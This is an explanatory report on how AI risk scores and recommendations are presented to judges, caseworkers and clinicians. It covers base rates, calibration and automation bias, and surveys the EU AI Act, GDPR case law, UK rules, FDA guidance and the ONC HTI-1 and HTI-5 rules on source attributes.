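# Transparency of AI Outputs Presented to Human Decision-Makers

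## What a reviewer sees and what the terms mean

Courts, hospitals, benefit offices and universities increasingly use AI systems to help their staff make decisions about people. Before setting bail or opening an investigation, a judge or caseworker may see a *risk score* (a number that ranks or estimates how likely a defined outcome is within a defined period), a *recommendation* (an action that the system proposes) or a machine-written summary of the file. Transparency here means giving each party the information about the system and its output that they need for their task.

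The *reviewer* is the person who sees the output and makes or confirms a decision. The *affected person* is the person the decision is about. A *provider* develops and supplies the system, and a *deployer* uses it and employs the reviewers. Reviewers are the main concern here because they have to turn an output into a decision, and they often see only the final result of a long process.

### From the data to the decision

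Bail hearings in the United States are a good first example because the formula behind one common score is public. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how likely a person is, if released before trial, to miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. It adds up points and uses no machine learning, but a judge who reads the result is in much the same position as someone reading a more complicated system's score. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a leaflet from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that helps courts use the tool, lists all nine factors and the points for each.

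In an invented example, a 21-year-old defendant is arrested for shoplifting while another charge is pending. He has one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one earlier jail sentence. On the new-arrest scale he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the jail sentence, for a total of 8. A table converts 7 or 8 points into a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. The same record gives him 3 out of 6 for the risk of missing court, and no flag for violence.

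The score is based on age, whether the current charge is violent, and criminal history. It leaves out the defendant's job, housing and family, and most of what makes a charge grave or trivial. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives the example of a person charged with a first-degree violent offence who scores very low because they have no record. Records can also be incomplete. *Retrospective Study for the Use of the Arnold Public Safety Assessment* (2023), which found that the PSA predicted poorly in Vermont, reported an official missed-court rate of 11% and a real rate that was probably higher. Such gaps distort both the score and the figures used to check it.

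The outcomes the PSA predicts are stand-ins for misconduct. A "new arrest" can be just a citation or summons. DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023), in *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, point out that arrests reflect what the police do as well as what the person did, and that people may miss court because they lack transport or childcare. They could check the score only on the 20,209 people in their data whom Fulton County, Georgia, had released. They excluded another 13,695 who stayed in jail until their cases ended, since a person in jail has no chance to miss court. The rates behind a score therefore describe only people whom judges were already willing to release.

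Many tools also combine different outcomes into one score. The Movement Alliance Project, an advocacy group, counted 267 jurisdictions and found that 68% used a tool with a single score for missed court and re-arrest. A judge who reads such a score cannot tell a forgetful defendant from one likely to offend again. The difference matters because court-date reminders can raise appearance rates by some 30 to 50 percent, according to research cited by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, but do not address the risk of re-arrest.

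Next, the number becomes a *risk band*, a range of scores under one label. COMPAS, a commercial assessment for offenders, sorts people by score into ten groups called deciles, then labels each decile low, medium or high. When DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, checked the COMPAS recidivism scale on probation cases, 53.8% of people in the high band had a new arrest, compared with 64.1% in the top decile alone. In the low band, the rate was 16.9% overall and 9.1% in the bottom decile. A reviewer who sees only the word "low" cannot tell which of the band's deciles a person is in.

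A label such as "low" also reflects a comparison that it doesn't show. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that a decile ranks a person relative to a norm group, which the agency's leadership selects. It warns that if the group consists of very violent offenders, a low decile may not mean a low risk of violence. The label for a given number also varies by scale and can vary by sex. A COMPAS score of 5 is "medium" for recidivism, "highly probable" for substance abuse and "unlikely" for financial problems. In the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*, 31 points on the general scale is "medium" for a man and "low" for a woman, while 31 points on the violence scale is "high" for a man.

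A recommendation adds a policy choice to a prediction. The PSA alone provides no recommendation. Each jurisdiction draws up its own grid, the Release Conditions Matrix, which matches pairs of scores to levels of release. A jurisdiction new to the tool has to draw up this grid before it knows its own success rate at any score. A person who scores 4 on both scales is assigned level 4 of 5 in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, but the lowest of three levels in the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court and Probation Department of Calaveras County, California. The comparison is rough because the levels may not carry the same conditions. A judge who sees only "level 4" doesn't see the two scores or the policy choice that turned them into a level.

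The deployer may add an *explanation*, a statement of what led the system to this particular output. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises courts to show the result for each factor. For the 21-year-old, these results would show that 3 of the 8 points came from the pending charge, but not whether that charge really was pending or how often people with his score are arrested again.

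All of this goes into a *case document*, the screen or report about one case. The PSA Scoring App, for instance, automates the scoring, brings in the local grid and prepares the report. A sample COMPAS page from Northpointe has a name, a date of birth and a screening date at the top. Below them is a chart of deciles from 1 to 10 under the headings Low, Medium and High. Each bar shows a rank, not a rate. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the quickest way to read the chart as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good", which the company considered simplistic but a good place to start.

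In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) describe a chain from algorithm to person to decision, and stress that a risk assessment informs the judge, who remains the final arbiter. The judge also hears the prosecutor and the defence and may learn things that the score does not include. Her order need not show how much the score influenced her.

### What "8" means

*Interpretability* is how well a given reader can work out what an output means for the decision at hand. The 21-year-old's 8 is not interpretable in this sense, because the judge cannot tell from it how likely he is to have a new arrest. The published tables convert points into scores and contain no outcome rates. The formula is still fully transparent, since anybody can redo the sum, and the points listed for each factor provide an explanation.

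No single figure would be right everywhere. His 8 points become a 5, and in Fulton County 44.8% of released people with a new-arrest score of 5 were arrested again. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports 34% for the same score in two judicial districts of New Mexico. For a missed-court score of 5, the difference is larger and in the opposite direction, with 24.3% in Fulton County and 50% in New Mexico. Some of the difference may arise because the New Mexico study covered only felonies and counted newly filed charges as well as arrests. But the scoring rules are the same, and a judge who relied on Atlanta's missed-court rate for a 5 would be badly wrong in Santa Fe. An 8 on a COMPAS scale is a different kind of number, which places a person above roughly 70% of the norm group.

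Writers on AI disagree about what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) defines interpretability as a model's ability to explain how it calculates specific decisions, and notes that people often use related terms interchangeably. *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018) calls a decision interpretable if someone can account for it explicitly from known features of the situation, and merely explainable if one can only identify the features that counted most. The PSA does very well by both definitions of "interpretable", but that doesn't help the judge understand it. For her purposes, the word has to mean interpretable to a particular reader. A buyer whose supplier advertises an "interpretable" model might reasonably ask who was able to interpret it, and for what decision.

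### What each party needs to know

Whether information is sufficient depends on the task. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) reflects this by defining transparency as stakeholders receiving relevant information. The judge in the bail hearing needs to know which event the score predicts and over what period, how often that event happens among defendants with this score in her own court, and which facts the score ignores. She also needs some idea of how uncertain the figure is. Severson and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers more information about uncertainty, especially for violent crime, where the PSA was worst at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk people.

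The defendant needs the formula and his own data to challenge the score. If his lawyer can show that the pending charge no longer existed when the police arrested him, the total drops 3 points, from 8 to 5, and the score drops from 5 to 4. The published leaflet is more useful to him than to the judge.

An auditor needs thousands of scored cases with their outcomes, as DeMichele and colleagues had, to find out whether the score works and whether it works equally well for men and women. One defendant's sheet is of little use to her. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (2021) separates global transparency, which concerns the entire system, from local transparency, which concerns one decision. The defendant's material is mostly local, while the auditor's is mostly global and belongs in the *system documentation*, such as instructions for use or a model card (a standard summary of what a model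 is for and how well it performs). The judge needs the local result and a few global facts, above all the outcome rate, in the case document. The technical detail should fit her training, as the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends for users generally.

### Base rates, calibration and reliance

The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. A reviewer needs it to tell whether a given risk is large. Among the people whom Fulton County released, 16.4% missed court, 24.5% had a new arrest and 7.4% had a new arrest for violence. The lowest score that triggers the PSA's violence flag is 4 on the violence scale. In Fulton County, 17.1% of the people with that score had a new violent arrest, which is more than twice the base rate of 7.4%, and about five in six did not.

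*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and the rates at which outcomes occur. If a system gives each of 100 people a 30% chance of an outcome and about 30 of them have it, the system is well calibrated at that level. In New York, DCJS found that actual and expected re-arrest rates were close across the deciles. DeMichele and colleagues checked a related property, whether the same score goes with the same rate in different groups. In their hypothetical example, a score of 4 means a 30% chance of a new arrest for men and 10% for women, so a court that set conditions by the score would burden the women too heavily. In Fulton County they found no significant difference of this sort by race. Calibration alone does not make a score useful, because a system that gave every defendant the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose between them.

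*Over-reliance* means following the output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to over-rely. Green and Chen describe how it leads people to miss the system's errors or to follow its output without considering information that contradicts it. They also describe *algorithm aversion*, a lower tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes than for other people's, which makes under-reliance more likely.

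A probability estimate can be wrong about a particular defendant if it used a false entry or ignored a fact that changes the odds. Otherwise, only a run of cases can show the error. An estimated 30% risk of missing a hearing is not wrong merely because the defendant attends every one. So a judge over-relies on the score if she keeps treating the 21-year-old as a 5 after his lawyer has disproved the pending charge. She under-relies if she disregards a sound score because one low-scoring defendant failed to appear last year.

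### An invented example with 1,000 cases

The figures below are invented. A system sorts 1,000 cases into three bands, and 100 of the 1,000 turn out to have the outcome.

| Band | Cases | With the outcome | Without the outcome | Rate within the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 45 | 105 | 30% |
| Medium | 350 | 35 | 315 | 10% |
| Low | 500 | 20 | 480 | 4% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

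A reviewer looking at one case reads across the row for its band. A case in the high band has a 30% chance of the outcome, three times the base rate, but 105 of the 150 cases in that band do not have it. The medium band's rate equals the base rate, so a reviewer who sees "medium" learns no more about the case than she would know about one chosen at random. A display can also present the high band's row as "45 in 150" or "a 70% chance of no outcome" without changing the table.

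The third column shows how the 100 outcomes are distributed across the bands. The high band contains 45 of them, and the other 55 are outside it, including 20 in the band labelled low. The high band therefore contains 45% of all outcomes, while 30% of the cases in that band have the outcome. For a decision about one person in the high band, the relevant figure is 30%.

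## Identify the legal duties that apply

The legal duties that apply to an AI output depend on how people use it. A hospital, a court and a lender could show their staff the same kind of score and have quite different duties to them. Anyone who builds or buys a display should therefore describe the decision it will support before looking up the rules.

### Describe the decision

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office in a European Union (EU) country buys a system that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of overpayment. A caseworker sees the score next to the claim and decides whether to stop the payment while she investigates. The vendor is the provider, the office is the deployer and the caseworker is the reviewer.

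The office should write down who makes the decision, whether that person may depart from the score without a superior's approval, and what field and country they work in. The country where the vendor is based matters less. A vendor in Texas still falls under the EU's AI Act if it sells the system in the EU or if its customers use the output there.

The office must also work out how far the score determines the result. Its staff handbook is poor evidence of this because it will probably state that the caseworker decides. Case records can show how often caseworkers stop payments at each level of the score, how long they take, and whether they depart from the score when the file contradicts it. If they stop 97 of every 100 payments with a score above 80, after spending two minutes on each, the score probably determines most of those results. A high rate of agreement is not enough to prove this,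 since caseworkers may have good reasons to agree with an accurate score.

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, US contractors use AI to screen requests for treatment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on health-care AI, cites a press report that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These figures are second-hand, but a deployer with similar records could show that its reviewers change outcomes.

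The human's role in a decision affects legal duties differently under each body of law. Under EU data protection law, a score that almost entirely determines the outcome can count as the decision itself. Under the AI Act, the vendor and the office owe most of their duties even if the caseworker decides freely. In US health care, software loses an exemption from device regulation if clinicians cannot check its reasoning. An assurance that "a human always decides" is therefore not enough to settle which duties apply under all three.

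### Check whether the AI Act covers the system

The AI Act places its most detailed duties on *high-risk* systems, which can qualify under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as education, employment, public benefits, credit, policing and the courts. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the one for medical devices, and AI that forms part of certain products regulated by those laws is also high-risk. The benefits score falls under Annex III because a public authority uses it to decide whether to grant, reduce or withdraw a benefit.

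Article 6 exempts an Annex III system that does not materially influence decisions, such as one that performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts incoming letters by type might qualify. The exemption never covers *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, so a vendor whose software scores claimants could not rely on it.

Simple points tables may not count as AI under the Act. Its definition, reproduced in an annotated copy of *Article 13*, covers a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and a recital excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A European court that adopted a table like the PSA's might therefore fall outside the Act, although its judges would have the same trouble interpreting a score of 8. Data protection law would still apply, since it covers automated processing of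 any kind.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. EU legislators postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Transitional rules give more leeway to systems on the market before those dates, so a buyer should ask when the vendor first sold the system. Whatever the answer, the contract should require the vendor to provide the information the buyer needs.

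### Article 13 and the instructions for use

Under Article 13, a provider must make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to this article. The table lists the required contents of the instructions, with invented entries for the benefits score.

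| What the instructions must contain | What the benefits office might read |
|---|---|
| Identity and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative | Whom to call when the scores look wrong |
| Intended purpose | To help caseworkers choose claims to check; unsuitable for stopping payments automatically |
| Accuracy and its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity, and known circumstances that may affect them | Test results, with a warning that accuracy drops for self-employed claimants |
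| Circumstances of use or foreseeable misuse that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Caseworkers may wrongly treat a high score as proof of fraud |
| Where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | The screen can list the five entries that raised the score most |
| When appropriate, performance for specific persons or groups | False alarms among single parents and among claimants under 25 |
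| When appropriate, specifications for input data, or relevant information about the training, validation and testing data | The system needs 12 months of income records; its training data came from two large cities |
| Where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output | A table that converts each range of scores into a rate of overpayment |
| Changes to the system that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment | The provider will retrain the model every year, which may alter the rate behind a score |
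| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | The rate appears beside the score, with a field for recording disagreement |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Five years of service, with quarterly updates |
| Where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs | How to export every score with its date and the caseworker's decision |

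The caseworker may never see this information. The Act defines a deployer as the person or body that uses the system "under its authority", which here means the office. A vendor can comply with this part of Article 13 by sending a complete, accurate manual to the procurement department, even if the caseworker sees only the number 74. Articles 14 and 26 cover how the information in the manual reaches her.

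The item on accuracy is also weaker than it looks, because a provider could report a single overall measure, such as how often the system ranks an overpaid claim above a correct one. The caseworker cannot learn from that measure what she needs to know, which is how many claims with a score near 74 turn out to be overpaid, preferably in her own office. The buyer should ask for the rates by score under the item on interpreting the output.

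This item is one of four, out of seven on the system's characteristics and performance, that carry a qualification such as "where applicable", so a reluctant provider may argue that it does not apply. But the general duty in the article's first paragraph has no such qualification. Its standard, "sufficiently transparent", is open to interpretation, yet it is hard to see how an office could interpret a score of 74 without knowing what tends to happen to claims that score 74. The draft European standards that support the Act may leave less open to interpretation.

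### Articles 14 and 26

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The provider must supply the system in a form that enables these people, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

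- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system provides information or recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret the output correctly, taking account of the available tools and methods;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
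- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For the benefits score, this would mean at least that the caseworker knows which claims the system handles badly, can interpret the score, and can keep the payment running despite it. A display with only an "accept" button would be hard to defend. So would one that let her accept the score with one click but required a long justification to reject it, because that design would push her towards accepting.

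Article 14 places a modest duty on providers regarding automation bias. They must enable people to remain aware of it, and a vendor might try to do this with a warning on the login page. Such a warning may not change what caseworkers do, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong score. Article 14 sets no maximum rate of over-reliance and does not require testing the display with real reviewers, so a deployer that wants to know whether its caseworkers catch errors has to find out for itself.

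The law is stricter about matches from remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a public place. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and no similar rule covers risk scores. EU or national law can waive the verification requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

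Article 26 requires the office, as deployer, to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker who needs her manager's signature to depart from the score has less authority than one who can decide alone, even if she understands the score perfectly, and needing the signature gives her a reason to agree with it. Support can include time, although the Act sets no minimum per case.

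The office must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, warn the provider and the authorities if it finds a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An appeal may last longer than six months, so an office that expects disputes should keep its records of scores and decisions for longer where data protection law allows.

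Many offices will feed the score into their own case-management software instead of using the vendor's screen, and the vendor's table of rates and list of contributing entries can be lost in the transfer. An office that omits them risks breaching the instructions for use, because the provider may have specified them as oversight measures. The contract should state which elements must appear wherever the score appears.

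The office must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 86, a claimant significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, subject to some exceptions. The caseworker will often have to help write that explanation, so she needs to understand the system's score well enough to describe its role.

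### Keep Article 50 separate

Article 50 also has "transparency" in its title, and buyers can easily confuse it with Article 13. It mainly covers telling people when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. For example, providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative systems must, with some exceptions, mark synthetic content in a form machines can detect, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), these obligations apply from 2 August 2026, well before the high-risk duties.

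Suppose the benefits office adds a tool that summarizes each file. The caseworker can see from a "generated by AI" label where the text came from, but not how often such summaries omit a document or whether this one did. If the tool is high-risk, the office should therefore ask for the information that Article 13 requires, even if the vendor offers the label as proof of "AI Act transparency".

### When a score counts as the decision

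The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018, independently of the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, safeguards must protect the person, and in cases of contract or consent these include the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision. Police forces and criminal courts mostly fall under a separate directive with similar rules.

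The EU Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 in SCHUFA (case C-634/21) that a company that produces scores can itself be making a decision, even when its customers make the final one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how the agency had calculated the score, it explained its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

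The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It reasoned partly that the person would otherwise usually be left without an explanation of the score. The lender makes the formal decision but usually cannot explain the score. The agency can explain it, but would have no duty to do so because it would not have made a decision.

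The Court set no threshold for "draws strongly". The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, so SCHUFA involved near-total reliance on the score. It is much harder to say whether the ruling covers a lender that rejects 60% of applicants with poor scores after looking at their income and savings. The ruling also concerned a score that one company passes to another. Its reasoning seems to cover the benefits office too, if caseworkers there nearly always stop payments above a certain score, but the Court did not decide that question.

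To stay outside Article 22, a deployer must ensure that the reviewer contributes something to the decision. She can do that only if she understands the score, has other evidence to compare it with and feels free to disagree. The information that Article 14 will require for oversight is already useful for this. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so deployers should check the wording in force when they rely on it.

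### What counts as a meaningful explanation

If a decision falls under Article 22, the affected person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained the phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient.

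The Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step of the computation does not meet that standard, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

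In the bail example, one such explanation would be that the defendant's total would drop from 8 to 5 without the pending charge. This might satisfy the Court, but the judge would still lack the re-arrest rate she needs.

A provider has no general right to refuse an explanation on the grounds that it would reveal a trade secret. A provider that makes this claim must submit the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side. A deployer that buys a score should make sure its contract lets it obtain and pass on the information it may have to explain.

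The judgment concerns the rights of the affected person and does not give the reviewer any. Those rights still matter to the reviewer in practice, because a claimant who rings the benefits office to ask why her payment stopped will speak to the caseworker.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

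The new rules allow significant automated decisions more widely than the EU's do, although tight limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations that make these decisions must have safeguards that give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Parliament did not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what does or does not qualify. AI guidance already issued by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. A caseworker who clicks "confirm" on a score she cannot interpret would struggle to meet those expectations, even if she has full authority on paper.

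UK courts may take account of SCHUFA but need not follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK left the EU. A UK agency whose scores lenders follow almost automatically cannot be sure how a court would apply the test to it. A cautious agency would assume that the lender's reviewer must properly review each score, and would give her the information she needs to do so.

### The FDA's condition for clinical software

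The United States has no general federal counterpart to Articles 13 and 14. Duties come from field-specific rules and court decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required written warnings with COMPAS scores. Health care has the most developed federal rules about what a reviewer can see.

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that supports clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must display or analyse medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. The fourth and central criterion is that the developer intends the professional to be able to *independently review the basis* for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

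This condition works as an incentive because a developer whose software fails it may still sell the product, but must then meet the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements for devices. The condition depends on what the developer intends, so software does not become a device merely because a clinician relies on it without looking at its basis.

In its guidance on clinical decision support software, finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how it interprets the condition. The guidance does not bind developers. It recommends that they state the software's intended use, users and patients, identify the medical information it takes as input, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in validation. The software should also show the clinician relevant facts about the individual case, such as missing data.

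The FDA also considers that a clinician who must act at once may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation, however well the developer has documented it. An alarm that calls for immediate treatment of sepsis is therefore a poor fit for the exemption, while a suggestion about next month's blood-pressure medication fits more easily.

In 2022 the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. In the 2026 revision, it says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The basis for a single recommendation matters more to the clinician because she has no alternatives on the screen to compare it with.

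### The rise and removal of the HTI-1 source attributes

A second federal rule covered the same clinician's record system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but Medicare pays hospitals less if they do not take part in its programme for exchanging health data, which requires certified software.

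In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) added requirements for predictive tools such as readmission scores. A developer that supplied such a tool as part of a certified product had to provide 31 *source attributes*, facts about the tool that many people compared to a nutrition label or a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic, these covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and population, known risks, data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association, also lists out-of-scope uses and the use of demographic data.

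From the start of 2025, developers had to make the attributes available in plain language. They could display the attributes directly, let users drill down to them or link to another page. A clinician could therefore use a compliant readmission score for years without ever seeing its attributes.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective on 28 December 2026, removes the duties to support the source attributes and to let users access and modify them. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that the rule removes the attributes for evidence-based tools too, which apply published clinical guidance instead of a predictive model.

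ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents its changes as a way to reduce burden and give developers more time for customers' needs. Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for removing the label in particular: clinicians rarely opened it during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. At the proposal stage, ONC had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

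The first of these reasons has some weight, because a clinician seeing a patient has little use for a page about funding sources and training data. But the National Law Review traces the finding of low use to what developers reported about their users, and developers bore the cost of the requirement. Low use is also to be expected when information is behind a link. It shows that this way of delivering the information failed to reach clinicians, but not whether they would use a few well-chosen facts next to the score.

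According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters who addressed the label opposed its removal, and some pointed out that the people who actually read it work in hospital governance, procurement and safety. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement as it stood. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, summarises the objection from hospitals and clinicians that the change would shift the burden of vetting AI onto them.

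This objection still applies despite ONC's point about the bedside. A committee deciding whether to turn on a readmission score needs to know whether the developer tested it on patients like the hospital's. If the committee never finds out, the clinician cannot learn it from the committee's training or the hospital's display.

ONC did respond to a wider complaint that deregulation would move costs to hospitals. It replied that customers probably pay for the functions already, and that separate charges might make prices clearer. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the expected savings as $108.1 million a year, or about $1.55 billion in present value. These figures cover the whole rule, which also removes 14 of 60 certification criteria, so they do not show what the source attributes cost. ONC's analysis assumes that developers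 will invest the savings rather than lower their prices.

Relying on other regulators leaves gaps. The FDA does not review software that meets the Cures Act's exemption. The nondiscrimination rule, as issued by the Department of Health and Human Services in 2024, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals got part of that information from the source attributes. After 28 December, hospitals still have this duty, but developers no longer have to supply the information under their certification.

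Developers may leave the existing labels in place, since ending a certification requirement does not oblige them to remove a function. But a label that nobody has to update may be worse than none if the developer has since retrained the model. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in purchase agreements and again with every model update. Holland & Knight's lawyers note that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether it will propose new disclosures.

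### Who owes what to whom

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider owes deployer an interpretable system and instructions for use | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider owes deployer a system that its overseers can understand, interpret, override and stop | Same dates as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer owes overseers training, authority and support, and owes affected persons notice of an Annex III system's use in decisions about them | Same dates as Article 13 |
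| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers owe people notice that they face AI or certain AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22, with SCHUFA | Whoever takes a solely automated decision, including some producers of scores, owes the affected person a lawful ground and safeguards | 25 May 2018; judgment of 7 December 2023 |
| GDPR, Article 15, with Dun & Bradstreet Austria | The same party owes the affected person, on request, an intelligible account of how it used their data | 25 May 2018; judgment of 27 February 2025 |
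| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | An organisation that decides without meaningful human involvement owes the affected person information, a hearing, human intervention and a way to contest | 5 February 2026 |
| Cures Act condition | Developer that wants the device exemption must enable clinicians to review the basis of recommendations | 13 December 2016; FDA guidance revised January 2026 |
| HTI-1 | Developer of certified software owes users source attributes for the decision tools it supplies | 1 January 2025 to 27 December 2026 |
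| HTI-5 | Ends the HTI-1 duties on source attributes and risk management; hospitals must rely on contracts and other law | 28 December 2026 |

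## Use standards and professional frameworks to define the duty

A vendor and a buyer can easily disagree about what the AI Act's phrase "sufficiently transparent" requires. Standards and professional codes contain more detailed wording, which a buyer can copy into a contract. Most are voluntary, but they bind a vendor who has agreed to them or a professional whose association or licensing board enforces them. A few also have some legal effect under a statute.

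The standards also differ in what an assessor could check. She might look for a document, audit a company's procedures or test a function on the screen, but she would rarely have to find out whether users understand the screen. A buyer whose vendor advertises compliance with "the transparency standard" should therefore ask which standard the vendor means and what the assessor checked.

### Lists of what to disclose

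ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 12792 in November 2025. It is a taxonomy, an ordered vocabulary of what an organisation might disclose about an AI system. ISO and IEC say that better understanding is a purpose of transparency, but their definition requires only that stakeholders receive relevant information. Stakeholders include customers, users, auditors, regulators and society at large.

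The taxonomy has four levels. The context level covers the system's social and environmental setting, including labour practices. The system level covers the system's purpose and performance, the model level covers the algorithm and how the developer built it, and the dataset level covers the data's sources and biases.

Most of the information a reviewer needs is about the system as a whole. Suppose a nurse planning discharges reads a score for each patient's risk of being readmitted within 30 days. The vendor might write under "intended purposes" that the score helps choose patients for a follow-up call, under "functional limitations" that it ignores stays at other hospitals, and under "precluded uses" that nobody should use it to decide when a patient goes home. A nurse who knew only the intended purpose could make a serious mistake, such as sending a patient home too early because of a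 low score.

The heading "human factors" is easy to miss among the technical characteristics, between the programming interface and the deployment methods. It would be a natural place to describe how nurses read the score during a busy shift. Two headings under quality and performance could also help her. "Runtime measurements" could list the readmission rates the hospital has observed since installing the system, and "comparison with alternative systems" could show whether the score does better than a simple count of previous admissions.

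iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), a catalogue entry for the European edition, describes the taxonomy as a consistent vocabulary rather than a set of prescriptive steps. The taxonomy has no pass mark, so two vendors could both follow it and disclose very different amounts. A buyer can fix this by specifying which entries the vendor must complete and which staff must receive each one. The standard also distinguishes a vendor's own declaration that it has met a requirement from third-party certification, and notes that neither is a legal guarantee.

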